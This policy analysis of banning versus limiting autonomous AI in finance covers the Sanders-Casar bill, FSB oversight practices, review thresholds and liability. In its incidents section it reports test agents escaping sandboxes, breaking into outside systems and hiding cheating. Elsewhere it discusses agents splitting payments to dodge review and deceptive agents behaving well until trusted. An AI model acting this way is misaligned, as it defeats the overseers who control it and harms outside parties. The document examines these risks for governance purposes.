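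The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Casar described this as a ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds to the list evading shutdown and recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. It reports that the bill would also forbid owning or funding such systems. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

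A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" systems, generally those that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and the department's approval before deploying it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

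The pause would have odd effects in finance. Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a large language model to draft better credit assessments for its loan officers. The model might well exceed the threshold, so the bank would have to wait, even though a person decides on every loan. The treasury agent needs almost no computing, so the bank could keep letting it move money without supervision. The provision on precursor characteristics, by contrast, might cover the treasury agent. If the provision amounts to a ban with no minimum size, a court could hold that the agent modifies its own functions when it resets its buffer.

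Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both were still in committee in early November. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, urged them to make the pause and the ban their top priority.

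The new majority improves the bill's chances but does not make it likely to become law soon. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump could veto it, and he has said his government will encourage superintelligence. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Supporters of AI regulation are divided too. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

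### What each proposal would forbid

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Trigger | What it would exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Development | The agent can write and run code beyond set limits | Semi-autonomous systems |
| Cohen and colleagues | Development | The agent plans over the long term and is sufficiently capable | Less capable agents, and systems that don't plan far ahead |
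| Buckmann and colleagues | Use | AI is responsible for a firm's risk management, or supervises firms autonomously | Partnerships between people and AI |
| Legitimacy argument | Use | Software makes a public economic decision that no person can explain and answer for | AI advice, and formulas that a legislature chose |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nothing specific | AI's influence over society grows too far | Not specified |
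| IDAIS | Development, deployment and use | The system can copy or improve itself without human approval | Improvement that people approve and assist |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Development and deployment | Superintelligence, or (on Casar's account) precursor characteristics | Most existing AI |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training, modification and new deployment | Training took at least 10²⁵ operations | Smaller systems |

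Only Buckmann and colleagues' position and the legitimacy argument are directly about economic governance. Kulveit and colleagues include the economy among the systems people could lose influence over. The other proposals would affect a bank or a tax authority only because they apply to AI everywhere. Sanders told reporters that AI could endanger the global financial system, but his bill has no special test for financial uses.

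A general bar would keep a superintelligent system out of a bank's treasury. But much of the software that now scores borrowers and blocks payments is small and does not modify itself in use, so the bar would not affect it. A legislature worried mainly about that software would need to bar particular uses, such as stopping a family's benefits without an official's decision.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

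Supporters of a bar can point to several cases in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues wrote their paper. More than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to a task they had been given, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and Meta acknowledged a similar incident, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders's office cited the incidents at all three companies when it announced the bill.

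The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their authority when no developer intends it, and that isolation can fail even at companies with great expertise. They support Mitchell and colleagues' warning about agents that find ways around their limits. The evidence for Cohen and colleagues' argument is mixed. These agents were not capable enough to conceal their dangerous behaviour from the tests, but the tests were still unsafe because they harmed outsiders.

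The incidents are much weaker evidence about economic systems in ordinary use. All of them happened during testing, and at Meta a configuration error had given the model internet access. None involved an agent that a bank had put in charge of loans, payments or trades. A supervisor also can't work out how often agents misbehave from a few serious incidents unless she knows how many runs ended normally.

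How far the evidence applies to a bank depends on what the bank lets its agent do. The treasury agent can only hold or release a payment, so it could not break into another company. The evidence applies much more closely to a general-purpose agent with a web browser, the ability to run code and access to customers' accounts. Criminals would also try to manipulate such an agent, which may make ordinary use more dangerous than a test.

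### Whether a bar would catch useful automation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argues that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. In economic governance, fraud blocking is the clearest example of a benefit that a careless bar could eliminate.

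A bar on all automated decisions in payments would be impractical. If a bank handled 10 million card payments a day and a person spent ten seconds approving each one, the bank would need nearly 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts, and shoppers would still have to wait for approval.

Supporters of a bar can reply that most of the proposals would leave a locked fraud filter alone, because it does not write code, make long-term plans or improve itself. Casar has also said that his bill would not pause all AI systems. A use-based bar could let the filter hold suspicious payments but require a person to review them. If the filter stopped one payment in a thousand and each review took five minutes, the bank would need about 104 reviewers a day, which would be expensive but possible.

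The reply is weaker for a fraud filter that updates itself. The IDAIS red line would cover the filter, so criminals might exploit a new weakness before anyone approved a fix. Legislators could exempt fraud detection, as the EU's AI Act does in its entry on credit scoring, but a bank might then close an unwanted customer's account and call it fraud prevention. Exempting a specific action, such as holding a payment for up to 24 hours, would be safer, though it could still leave the bakery's staff without their wages for a day.

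Supporters of the broader bars accept that some benefits will be lost or delayed. They argue that a legislature can repeal a bar that proves too strict, whereas people who lose control of an AI system may be unable to regain it. This is persuasive for a system that could disempower humanity, but much less so for the treasury agent, because the bank can switch it off, though its worst mistakes would be expensive.

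### Whether firms would evade a bar

A bank could respond to a bar on autonomous lending by hiring someone to sign whatever the software recommends. Evidence is mixed on whether human reviewers restrain such systems.

This objection applies equally to any law that depends on human involvement, including Britain's existing rules on automated decisions. A bar on self-optimisation would be harder to evade through token human approval than a bar on autonomy, because a supervisor can examine the software's code and permissions to see whether it is able to rewrite its own rule, without judging how carefully anyone read a file. That advantage would be lost if the law allowed changes that a person had approved. The IDAIS red line does allow them, so an employee could satisfy its wording by approving every change without checking any.

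A firm could also move the activity abroad. A benefits office or a central bank can't, so a bar on public decisions would be the easiest to enforce. A lender could run its software in another country, but it would still need permission to lend in many of the places where its customers live, and a government could make compliance a condition. Trading is harder to control because if an exchange in London refused orders from prohibited algorithms, investors might trade the same bonds elsewhere.

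For AI development, the fear is that if one country bans a kind of AI, another will build it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Trump regards AI as a race with China that the United States must win. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls to limit development elsewhere, but other countries might refuse to cooperate.

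Size also affects how easily a government can detect a violation. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs many specialised chips, which are hard to hide and which governments can track. The treasury agent could run on a laptop. A supervisor enforcing a bar on small self-optimising systems would have to inspect the banks and find out which programs can release payments and who last changed their rules.

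## The case for autonomy within limits

Once a supervisor knows which programs can release payments, she can limit them instead of forbidding them. Most financial authorities prefer this approach. They would let a system act alone where its mistakes would be small, easy to reverse and quick to stop, and would require more human control as the possible damage grows. A fraud filter might hold a card payment for an hour without human approval, but an agent about to send £20 million abroad would have to wait for a signature.

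### Which actions are worth reviewing

A bank can estimate which payments a person should check. Let *r* be the cost of one review, *p* the share of payments the agent misdirects, *u* the share of the misdirected money that the bank never recovers, and *d* the share of errors that a reviewer notices. A review saves more than it costs if the payment is larger than:

*V* = *r* ÷ (*p* × *u* × *d*)

Suppose a review costs £5, the agent misdirects one payment in 10,000, the bank permanently loses half of the misdirected money, and reviewers notice 80% of errors. *V* is then £125,000. If the bank could recover 90%, *V* would rise to £625,000, so reversible payments need less checking. If the agent made ten times as many errors and the bank still lost half the money, *V* would fall to £12,500.

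The formula treats errors one at a time, but a faulty agent can repeat the same error until someone stops it. If it sends 400 payments an hour, a fault that staff notice after 15 minutes affects 100 payments, while one that runs from Friday evening to Monday morning affects about 25,000. Authorities therefore care about how quickly a firm can halt a system as well as how much each action is worth.

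The estimate also leaves out harm to anyone but the bank, such as a family whose house purchase falls through because the money was misdirected. A supervisor would want to include those losses, which would lower *V*. And nobody knows the error rate of a new agent.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board published 12 practices for financial firms as a draft in June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The final version ties the intensity of human oversight to the importance and risk of each use and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The draft said much the same. The final version adds that more intensive oversight is critical for higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval,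 CNA reported.

The Board's June draft describes six forms of human oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves every decision. This may suit health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed.
- **AI-in-the-loop:** software monitors the AI and alerts people, who stay in control.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person steps in periodically or when necessary, for example when a chatbot detects that a customer is getting frustrated.
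- **Human-in-command:** people decide how much autonomy a system has, set its limits and manage its overall effects. The Board has highly autonomous systems such as agents in mind here.
- **Kill switch:** a person halts the system or restricts it, possibly in stages that hand the work back to staff.
- **Contestability:** people can appeal against an output, such as a refused loan.

A firm can combine several of these. The bank using the hypothetical treasury agent might fix the range of the agent's buffer (human-in-command), send the treasurer an alert when the account runs low (human-on-the-loop) and give her an off-switch. Contestability would add little, because another bank could complain about a late payment only after the delay had happened.

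The draft adds boundaries for agents. A firm defines some actions that an agent may never take and others that need a person's approval. The bank might forbid its treasury agent to change a payee's account number, and require approval for the first payment to any new payee. Each prohibition bars the agent from only one action and leaves the bank free to use it for everything else.

The draft's strictest controls are for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money:

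- One person, or two, must authorise any transaction above a certain value.
- The agent has no direct access to payment systems, so a person has to execute its instructions.
- The firm keeps an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

The draft doesn't suggest a value for the threshold. The restriction on access could also make the threshold pointless, because if a person has to execute every payment, exempting those below £1 million from approval saves little work, and the treasury agent becomes a decision-support tool. But the Board presents these controls as steps that firms take, so a bank can adopt the threshold without the restriction. The restriction makes most sense for a new agent, or for one that reads emails from strangers, who could hide instructions in them.

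Firms should also check whether their reviewers are effective. The Board suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged (rubber-stamping), or who override it so often that it may be pursuing the wrong goal. It recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Staff who helped to build a system should not monitor it.

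A reviewer who approves nearly every payment isn't necessarily rubber-stamping, and neither is a loan officer who nearly always follows a credit score. If an AI agent misdirects one payment in 10,000, a reviewer who checks 100 a day will come across an error only about once every 100 working days. Investigators would therefore also need to know how long she spent on each payment.

The Financial Stability Board expects firms to need software to help monitor their agents as they use more of them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea, which their international body calls "AI as a judge". A monitoring system can check every payment, but if it uses the same underlying model as the agent, it may well miss the same errors. The Board's draft holds firms and individuals accountable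 even when machines do most of the monitoring.

### Guidance in Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly. A company following it would choose suitable tasks, restrict the agent's tools and data, and set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. The risk assessment considers, among other factors, whether an action can be reversed. The framework covers every industry, so a bank would have to decide for itself what counts as a serious payment error.

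The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both the central bank and the financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover AI agents as well as older models. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would apply stronger controls to uses with higher ratings. A model that suggests replies to customers would need much less control than an agent that approves loans.

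In its 2026 Risk Monitor on 2 December, the Swiss regulator FINMA warned that AI models and agents increase the risk of poor decisions, data leaks and difficulties in detecting money laundering (CNA's *Swiss regulator warns of rising cyberattack risk for financial sector*, 2026). Marianne Bourgoz, a member of FINMA's executive board, said that a firm's use of AI should not outpace its ability to manage the risks. She also warned that agents could gain access to sensitive data, applications and business processes, giving attackers new ways in (Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken*). FINMA did not call for a ban, but EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026) reports that it is examining when a person should review an agent's actions.

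Little of this guidance has the force of law:

| Document | Legally binding? | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's practices | No | National supervisors may draw on them |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Organisations adopt it voluntarily |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposed guidelines | No | Guidelines of this kind can affect how the Authority rates a firm's risk |
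| FINMA's 2024 guidance on AI | No | It shapes how supervisors assess a firm |
| FINMA's 2026 Risk Monitor | No | It tells firms what worries the regulator |
| RTS 6, the EU regulation on trading algorithms | Yes | Firms must limit an algorithm's orders and be able to cancel them all |

Banks still have reasons to follow guidance that isn't binding. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the Board's practices will influence supervisors because they combine what major regulators already ask for. Goldblum's *Regulatory update AI* (2026) reports that FINMA's supervisors use the 2024 guidance to judge whether a firm is ready for AI. Switzerland has deliberately avoided a general AI law, as Mondaq notes, but its financial laws apply whatever technology a firm uses. A Swiss bank whose AI agent loses customers' money could therefore break a binding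 law, even though the guidance on agents is optional.

### Breeden on human approval

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden of the Bank of England argued that it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does when, for example, it trades or shops. A customer who tells an agent to refill the fridge doesn't want to approve the milk, the eggs and the butter separately. But if the customer approves only the general instruction, someone has to decide how she consents to a series of purchases and who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing. Breeden expects these to be among the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards.

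The speech marks a change in the Bank's emphasis. In her letter to Parliament earlier in the year, Breeden had stressed that the Bank's principles on model risk apply whatever technology a bank uses. In June she questioned whether such technology-neutral rules would remain sufficient. She said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. She also raised the possibility of market-wide halts for faulty AI models, but she announced no new rule and didn't say that people should stop approving the most dangerous actions.

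### The arithmetic of review

Simple arithmetic supports Breeden's point. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take about 833 hours a day. One person could review the largest 1%, or 100 payments, in about 8 hours.

That one reviewer may see most of the money. Suppose the largest 100 payments are all worth at least £1 million and average £5 million, while the other 9,900 average £20,000. She would see £500 million of the day's £698 million, or about 72%, but not the remaining £198 million.

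An error in the smaller payments can still be expensive. If the agent uses a wrong account number for 300 payments of £20,000, the bank sends £6 million to a stranger, even though no single payment comes near the £1 million threshold.

An agent might also learn to avoid the threshold. Payments that wait for a signature tend to go out late, and each late-payment penalty worsens the treasury agent's score. If the agent can divide a payment of £10 million into 11 payments of about £909,000, they will all go out on time without review. It can learn to do this by trying different payment sizes and keeping the ones that score well, without any intention to deceive the reviewer.

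A cumulative limit addresses both problems. The bank might let the agent send no more than £2 million a day to any one account without review. That would stop payments to the wrong account number after the first 100, and would hold the third part of the divided £10 million. The bank also needs a limit on the total across all accounts. With only the £1 million threshold, 9,900 unreviewed payments could add up to almost £9.9 billion if the bank had the money. A total daily limit of £250 million would cap the damage while leaving room for the £198 million sent on an ordinary day.

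The limit should cover any 24-hour period, not each calendar day. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can send £250 million just before and another £250 million just after. A cumulative limit will also stop legitimate payments on busy days, such as the end of the month, when many companies pay their staff. If the treasurer has to raise the limit every month, she may start doing it without checking.

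The bank can also review a random sample of the smaller payments. Checking 99 of the 9,900 would take another 8 hours or so. If 300 of the 9,900 had the wrong account number, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one payment were wrong, the chance would be 1%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch repeated errors but not isolated ones. All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the errors they see, and the evidence on that is mixed.

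### Tools for enforcing limits

An operating envelope sets out the conditions, actions and amounts within which a system may act by itself. The treasury agent's envelope could combine a list of approved payees, the £1 million threshold and the cumulative limits. Separate software should enforce the envelope so that the agent can't change it. The Board's June draft also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for their tasks. For example, an agent that pays suppliers doesn't need access to customers' mortgage files.

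A bank that runs several agents needs to know which one did what. The Board suggests giving each agent its own documented identifier, as a bank gives each employee a login. Identifiers also help the bank enforce cumulative limits. If ten agents can each send £250 million and nobody adds up their payments, the bank's real limit is £2.5 billion. The bank has to link every agent to the account it pays from and count all the payments together, including those made by any agents that its agents create.

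Logs record what an agent did to reach its result. The Board's draft suggests recording the reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools the agent used, and the final outcome, including what the agent counted as success. Staff should look for unusual access patterns, such as an agent that opens far more customer records than its task requires. The records of tools and data are probably more reliable than the agent's written reasoning, which may not describe what determined its action.

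Firms can also increase an agent's authority in stages. The Board's draft suggests limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident the agent can deal with them safely. The treasury agent might begin by making suggestions, then release payments below £10,000, and later those below £1 million.

We can use statistics to estimate roughly how long each stage should last. If an agent makes *n* payments without an error, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 payments without an error, or only three days at 10,000 payments a day. But someone has to confirm that there were no errors. Checking every payment would take 2,500 hours, and waiting for unpaid suppliers to complain might take weeks.

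The calculation assumes that the agent and its work stay the same. If the agent retunes itself every night, several versions of it made the 30,000 payments. Success with small payments may also be weak evidence of how the agent would handle large ones, which could go to different payees under different contracts.

Cohen and colleagues' argument for a bar is especially strong against staged increases, because a sufficiently capable agent could recognise that it was on probation and behave well until the bank trusted it. Supporters of limits can answer that the bank never has to remove the envelope, so even a deceitful agent could send only £250 million a day without review. That is a good answer if the envelope holds, but software barriers can fail, as they did when agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July. An agent that can run code and reach the internet would have far more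 opportunities to get round such a barrier than the treasury agent does.

### Certificates and disclosure

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence about how its agent behaves. The body would assess the case and certify the highest of their five autonomy levels at which the agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and working environment. A developer that changed any of these significantly would need a new certificate. Other firms could also consult the certificate before letting their own agents deal with the certified agent.

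A certificate would give a bank an independent assessment, which it currently has to arrange for itself. But the treasury agent would be at level 5 whether it could send £1,000 or £1 billion, because the level describes only the user's role. A financial supervisor would need the certificate to include the operating envelope as well as the level. The certifying body would also need to be independent of the developers who pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many securities that later defaulted.

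Developers publish little that a certifier could use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents. Only four had a system card, a published safety document, written for the agent itself. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information on testing by outsiders for 23.

The Index relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them. It also covers products on general sale, and a bank can demand more from a supplier than the public gets. The Board's June draft advises firms to include rights to information and audits in their contracts. It warns that system cards may not explain how to integrate an agent safely into a financial firm. A small lender that buys a packaged agent may lack the bargaining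 power to get anything better.

### Whether competition would loosen the limits

Critics of this approach expect the limits to loosen over time. Suppose one bank raises its threshold for review from £1 million to £2 million. It needs fewer reviewers, its payments go out faster, and nothing goes wrong for a year. Its rivals do the same to keep up, and the first bank then raises its threshold to £5 million. This is a small version of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which each firm makes a sensible decision and people gradually lose control. A year without problems is also poor evidence of safety if the danger is a huge loss that happens once in 20 years.

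The final version of the Financial Stability Board's guidance lists "reduced competitiveness" among the risks of *not* adopting AI, according to PYMNTS. A bank's directors could cite that passage to support giving an agent more authority.

One reply is that a supervisor can set the same limits for every bank, as supervisors already do with minimum capital requirements. No bank could then gain an advantage over its domestic rivals by reviewing less. This would work only with binding limits, which most current guidance on agents does not set. Banks in countries with looser rules could still undercut the others.

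Another reply is that limits can also become stricter. The Board strengthened its recommendations on agents between June and October 2026, partly because more firms wanted to use agents. But four months of drafting is weak evidence, and a bank faces no penalty for ignoring the stronger wording.

A bar would face the same pressure, since firms would lobby for exemptions. But a legislature usually has to vote in public to weaken a bar, while a bank's risk committee can double a threshold in an afternoon without telling anyone. A supervisor could reduce that difference by requiring banks to report every increase and the evidence for it, and to return to the old threshold automatically after a serious error. The reports would also let the supervisor see whether all the banks were raising their thresholds together, which she couldn't tell from any single bank's records.

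## The case against special rules on autonomy

Opponents of special rules want the law to forbid harmful conduct and hold firms responsible for the results, whatever technology they use. On this view, a bank that sends £6 million to a stranger should bear the loss whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent chose the account number. A supervisor who collects every bank's thresholds for reviewing agents must first decide which software counts as an agent. Opponents think she should look at what happens to customers' money instead.

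Under this approach, called technology neutrality, a rule attaches duties to an activity, such as lending, without mentioning the tools. A lender that refuses applicants because of their sex breaks the same law whether the decision came from a loan officer, a scorecard or an AI agent. Nobody has to decide how autonomous the agent is or whether its latest retuning was a substantial modification.

### Who takes this position

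The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), put the industry's case to the Financial Stability Board in July, responding to the Board's draft practices. The GFMA represents large banks and other capital-market firms through three regional trade bodies. Its members would pay to comply with any new rules and to employ staff to review agents' work, so they have an interest in keeping both to a minimum.

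GFMA wants guidance to stay technology-neutral and to let firms rely on their existing controls for models, suppliers and cyber security. It argues that rigid rules about particular technologies would quickly become obsolete. It objects to any wording that might require human oversight in all circumstances. It says automated alerts and independent tests may work better for low-risk uses than a manual review that adds nothing. GFMA also opposed the idea of "synthetic employees", which the Board later dropped.

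In its response, GFMA objects to separate rules triggered by autonomy, but it accepts that the degree of autonomy should affect how seriously a firm treats a use of AI. It also accepts that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose abilities may change afterwards. It wants each firm to develop its own way of judging what matters, which would leave that judgement to the firms that pay for stricter controls.

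The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, takes a similar view. In a framework issued on 4 November 2026, it tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk (OCC, 2026). The framework covers the generative and agentic systems that the agencies' April guidance on models had left out, but it creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

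Federal policy also generally favours few special rules. The White House's 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two executive orders signed the same day rely on existing powers rather than a comprehensive new framework, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

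These policies carry out only half of the position. Its supporters want to regulate harm and responsibility instead of technology, and removing rules on AI does not by itself make anyone more accountable.

### Liability as an alternative

Companies are already responsible for much of what their software does. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him, without needing a law on chatbots or a way to classify their level of autonomy.

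Liability can also prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Suppose a bank's payment agent has a 10% chance each year of misdirecting £6 million that the bank can't recover, an expected loss of £600,000 a year. A control that halves the chance would cut the expected loss by £300,000 a year. If it costs £200,000 a year, the bank should buy it without being told to. The bank probably knows better than any legislator whether that control should be a human signature, a list of approved payees or a second program.

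In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, who works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, makes a broader version of this argument. He says firms often have strong incentives to fix problems that threaten their money or reputation, and that markets can respond faster than regulators. He also distinguishes technologies "born free", in unregulated areas, from those "born captive", in areas already regulated. Finance clearly belongs in the second group. He warns against "ready, fire, aim" rulemaking, in which governments act before they understand the problem.

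Broughel commended OpenAI for promising a fifth of its computing power to a safety project called Superalignment, but the company dissolved that team in 2024. A voluntary promise is much weaker than liability, since nobody can sue when a company abandons it. But voluntary standards may still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that the accord on AI controls and audits, which six technology companies signed at the White House in September, could shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

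The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when firms know more than regulators about the risks, and it costs little to administer because courts act only after an accident. Regulation has the advantage when firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Insurance helps when firms can't pay. But *American Banker* cites a report that standard policies leave significant gaps for AI, even though American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

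### Autonomy as a measure of danger

A program that texts customers the day before their credit card bill is due may be completely autonomous, but the worst it usually does is annoy them. An AI model that advises a bank's directors to buy a rival has almost no autonomy, since the directors decide. But if the model overvalues the rival's mortgages and the directors believe it, the purchase could ruin the bank. Special rules that start at a certain level of autonomy would cover the reminder program but not the model, even though the model's mistakes could do far more harm.

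The OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. People may cite this example for the same point, but it is evidence against using sophistication as a measure of danger. The simple agent is more autonomous, and its power to act makes it dangerous. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, and the last two are close to what the published scales call autonomy. The OCC adds that uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter restrictions on autonomy.

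Autonomy is a poor guide to risk when the tasks differ, as with the reminder and the merger, but a better one when the task stays the same. An agent that sends £20 million abroad by itself is riskier than an identical agent that waits for a competent treasurer to check the payment. This supports a rule that combines autonomy with the size of the possible loss, which is roughly what supporters of limits propose, rather than one that ignores autonomy.

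Supervisors also ask about autonomy specifically. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), American regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how to shut the systems down.

### Threats at machine speed

Requiring human approval before a bank can block a payment could help criminals who use AI. The OCC reported in May that AI makes it possible to commit fraud rapidly and increases the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber attacks on banks, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). Suppose a thief's software makes 300 transfers of £2,000 from stolen accounts in five minutes. If the law required an analyst to approve each block, and she needed five minutes to review a transfer, she would finish her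 first review as the last of the £600,000 left.

This is a very good argument for letting software block payments but a much weaker one for letting it send them, because a bank under attack rarely needs to pay unknown recipients faster. Speed alone also does not require a self-optimising system, since a locked fraud filter can stop a transfer in a fraction of a second.

Cyber defence is harder, because the defensive action may do damage. An agent that finds an intruder on a payments server might disconnect it within seconds, and every customer's wages would be late. Waiting for a person could let the intruder reach the next server. A neutral rule would hold the bank responsible for both kinds of loss and let it decide how far to trust the agent. That seems reasonable when the bank bears most of the loss from either mistake.

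### The cost of delay

Delaying a new system deprives people of its benefits. These people are easy to overlook because they often can't tell what the delay has done to them. A pensioner who loses savings to fraud, for example, doesn't know that a better model awaiting approval would have prevented the loss. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the April guidance on models recognises the risk of not using them, whereas the guidance it replaced was designed to deal with bad models.

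Regulators have expressed similar concerns. In December 2025 the OCC warned that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance" (RegReport, *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed*, 2025). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures Americans' bank deposits, doesn't want its examinations to deter useful technology, and has asked how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*). However, the OCC's warning is about banks' performance, and what raises a bank's profits doesn't always benefit its customers.

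Whether delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the worst case. Suppose a bank's fraud model would save customers £1 million a month and special approval takes nine months, so waiting costs £9 million. If there is a 5% chance that the approval process finds a flaw that would have cost £100 million, the expected benefit of waiting is £5 million, and the bank should go ahead without it. If the flaw would have cost £1 billion, the expected benefit is £50 million, and the bank should wait. The argument from delay is persuasive for systems that can do only limited damage, which a sensible special rule would exempt anyway.

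### Rules against discretion

Special rules on autonomy usually assume that a person's judgement makes a decision safer. Economists have long had a reason to doubt this for some public decisions. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that well-meaning and well-informed policymakers can get worse results by choosing the best action each time than by following a fixed rule. The problem is called time inconsistency. With inflation, it works like this:

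1. The central bank promises 2% inflation.
2. Workers and firms believe it and agree wages for the coming year.
3. With wages fixed, the bank can create jobs by allowing higher inflation, because firms' prices rise while their wage bills don't. Breaking the promise now looks like the best policy.
4. Workers and firms see this coming, so next time they agree higher wages.
5. The bank must now accept high inflation or cause a recession by fighting it. If it accepts, the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

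A small model with invented numbers shows the trap. Let *x* be the number of percentage points by which inflation exceeds 2%, and *e* the excess that people expected when they agreed wages. The bank wants to keep this cost low:

*Cost* = *x*²/2 − 3(*x* − *e*)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the gain from jobs when inflation is a surprise. If people expect no excess inflation, keeping the promise gives a loss of 0, while raising inflation by three points gives a loss of −4.5, which is a net gain. But people work this out and expect the three points, so the surprise disappears and the loss is 4.5. If the bank could bind itself to *x* = 0 and people believed it, the loss would stay at 0.

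The best-known rule for interest rates is one that John Taylor published in 1993:

*i* = *p* + 0.5*y* + 0.5(*p* − 2) + 2

Here *i* is the central bank's interest rate, *p* is inflation over the past year, and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its trend. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is Taylor's assumption about the normal interest rate after inflation. If inflation is 4% and there is no output gap, the rule gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7%. At 2% inflation it gives 4%. The interest rate rises by three percentage points when inflation rises by two, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

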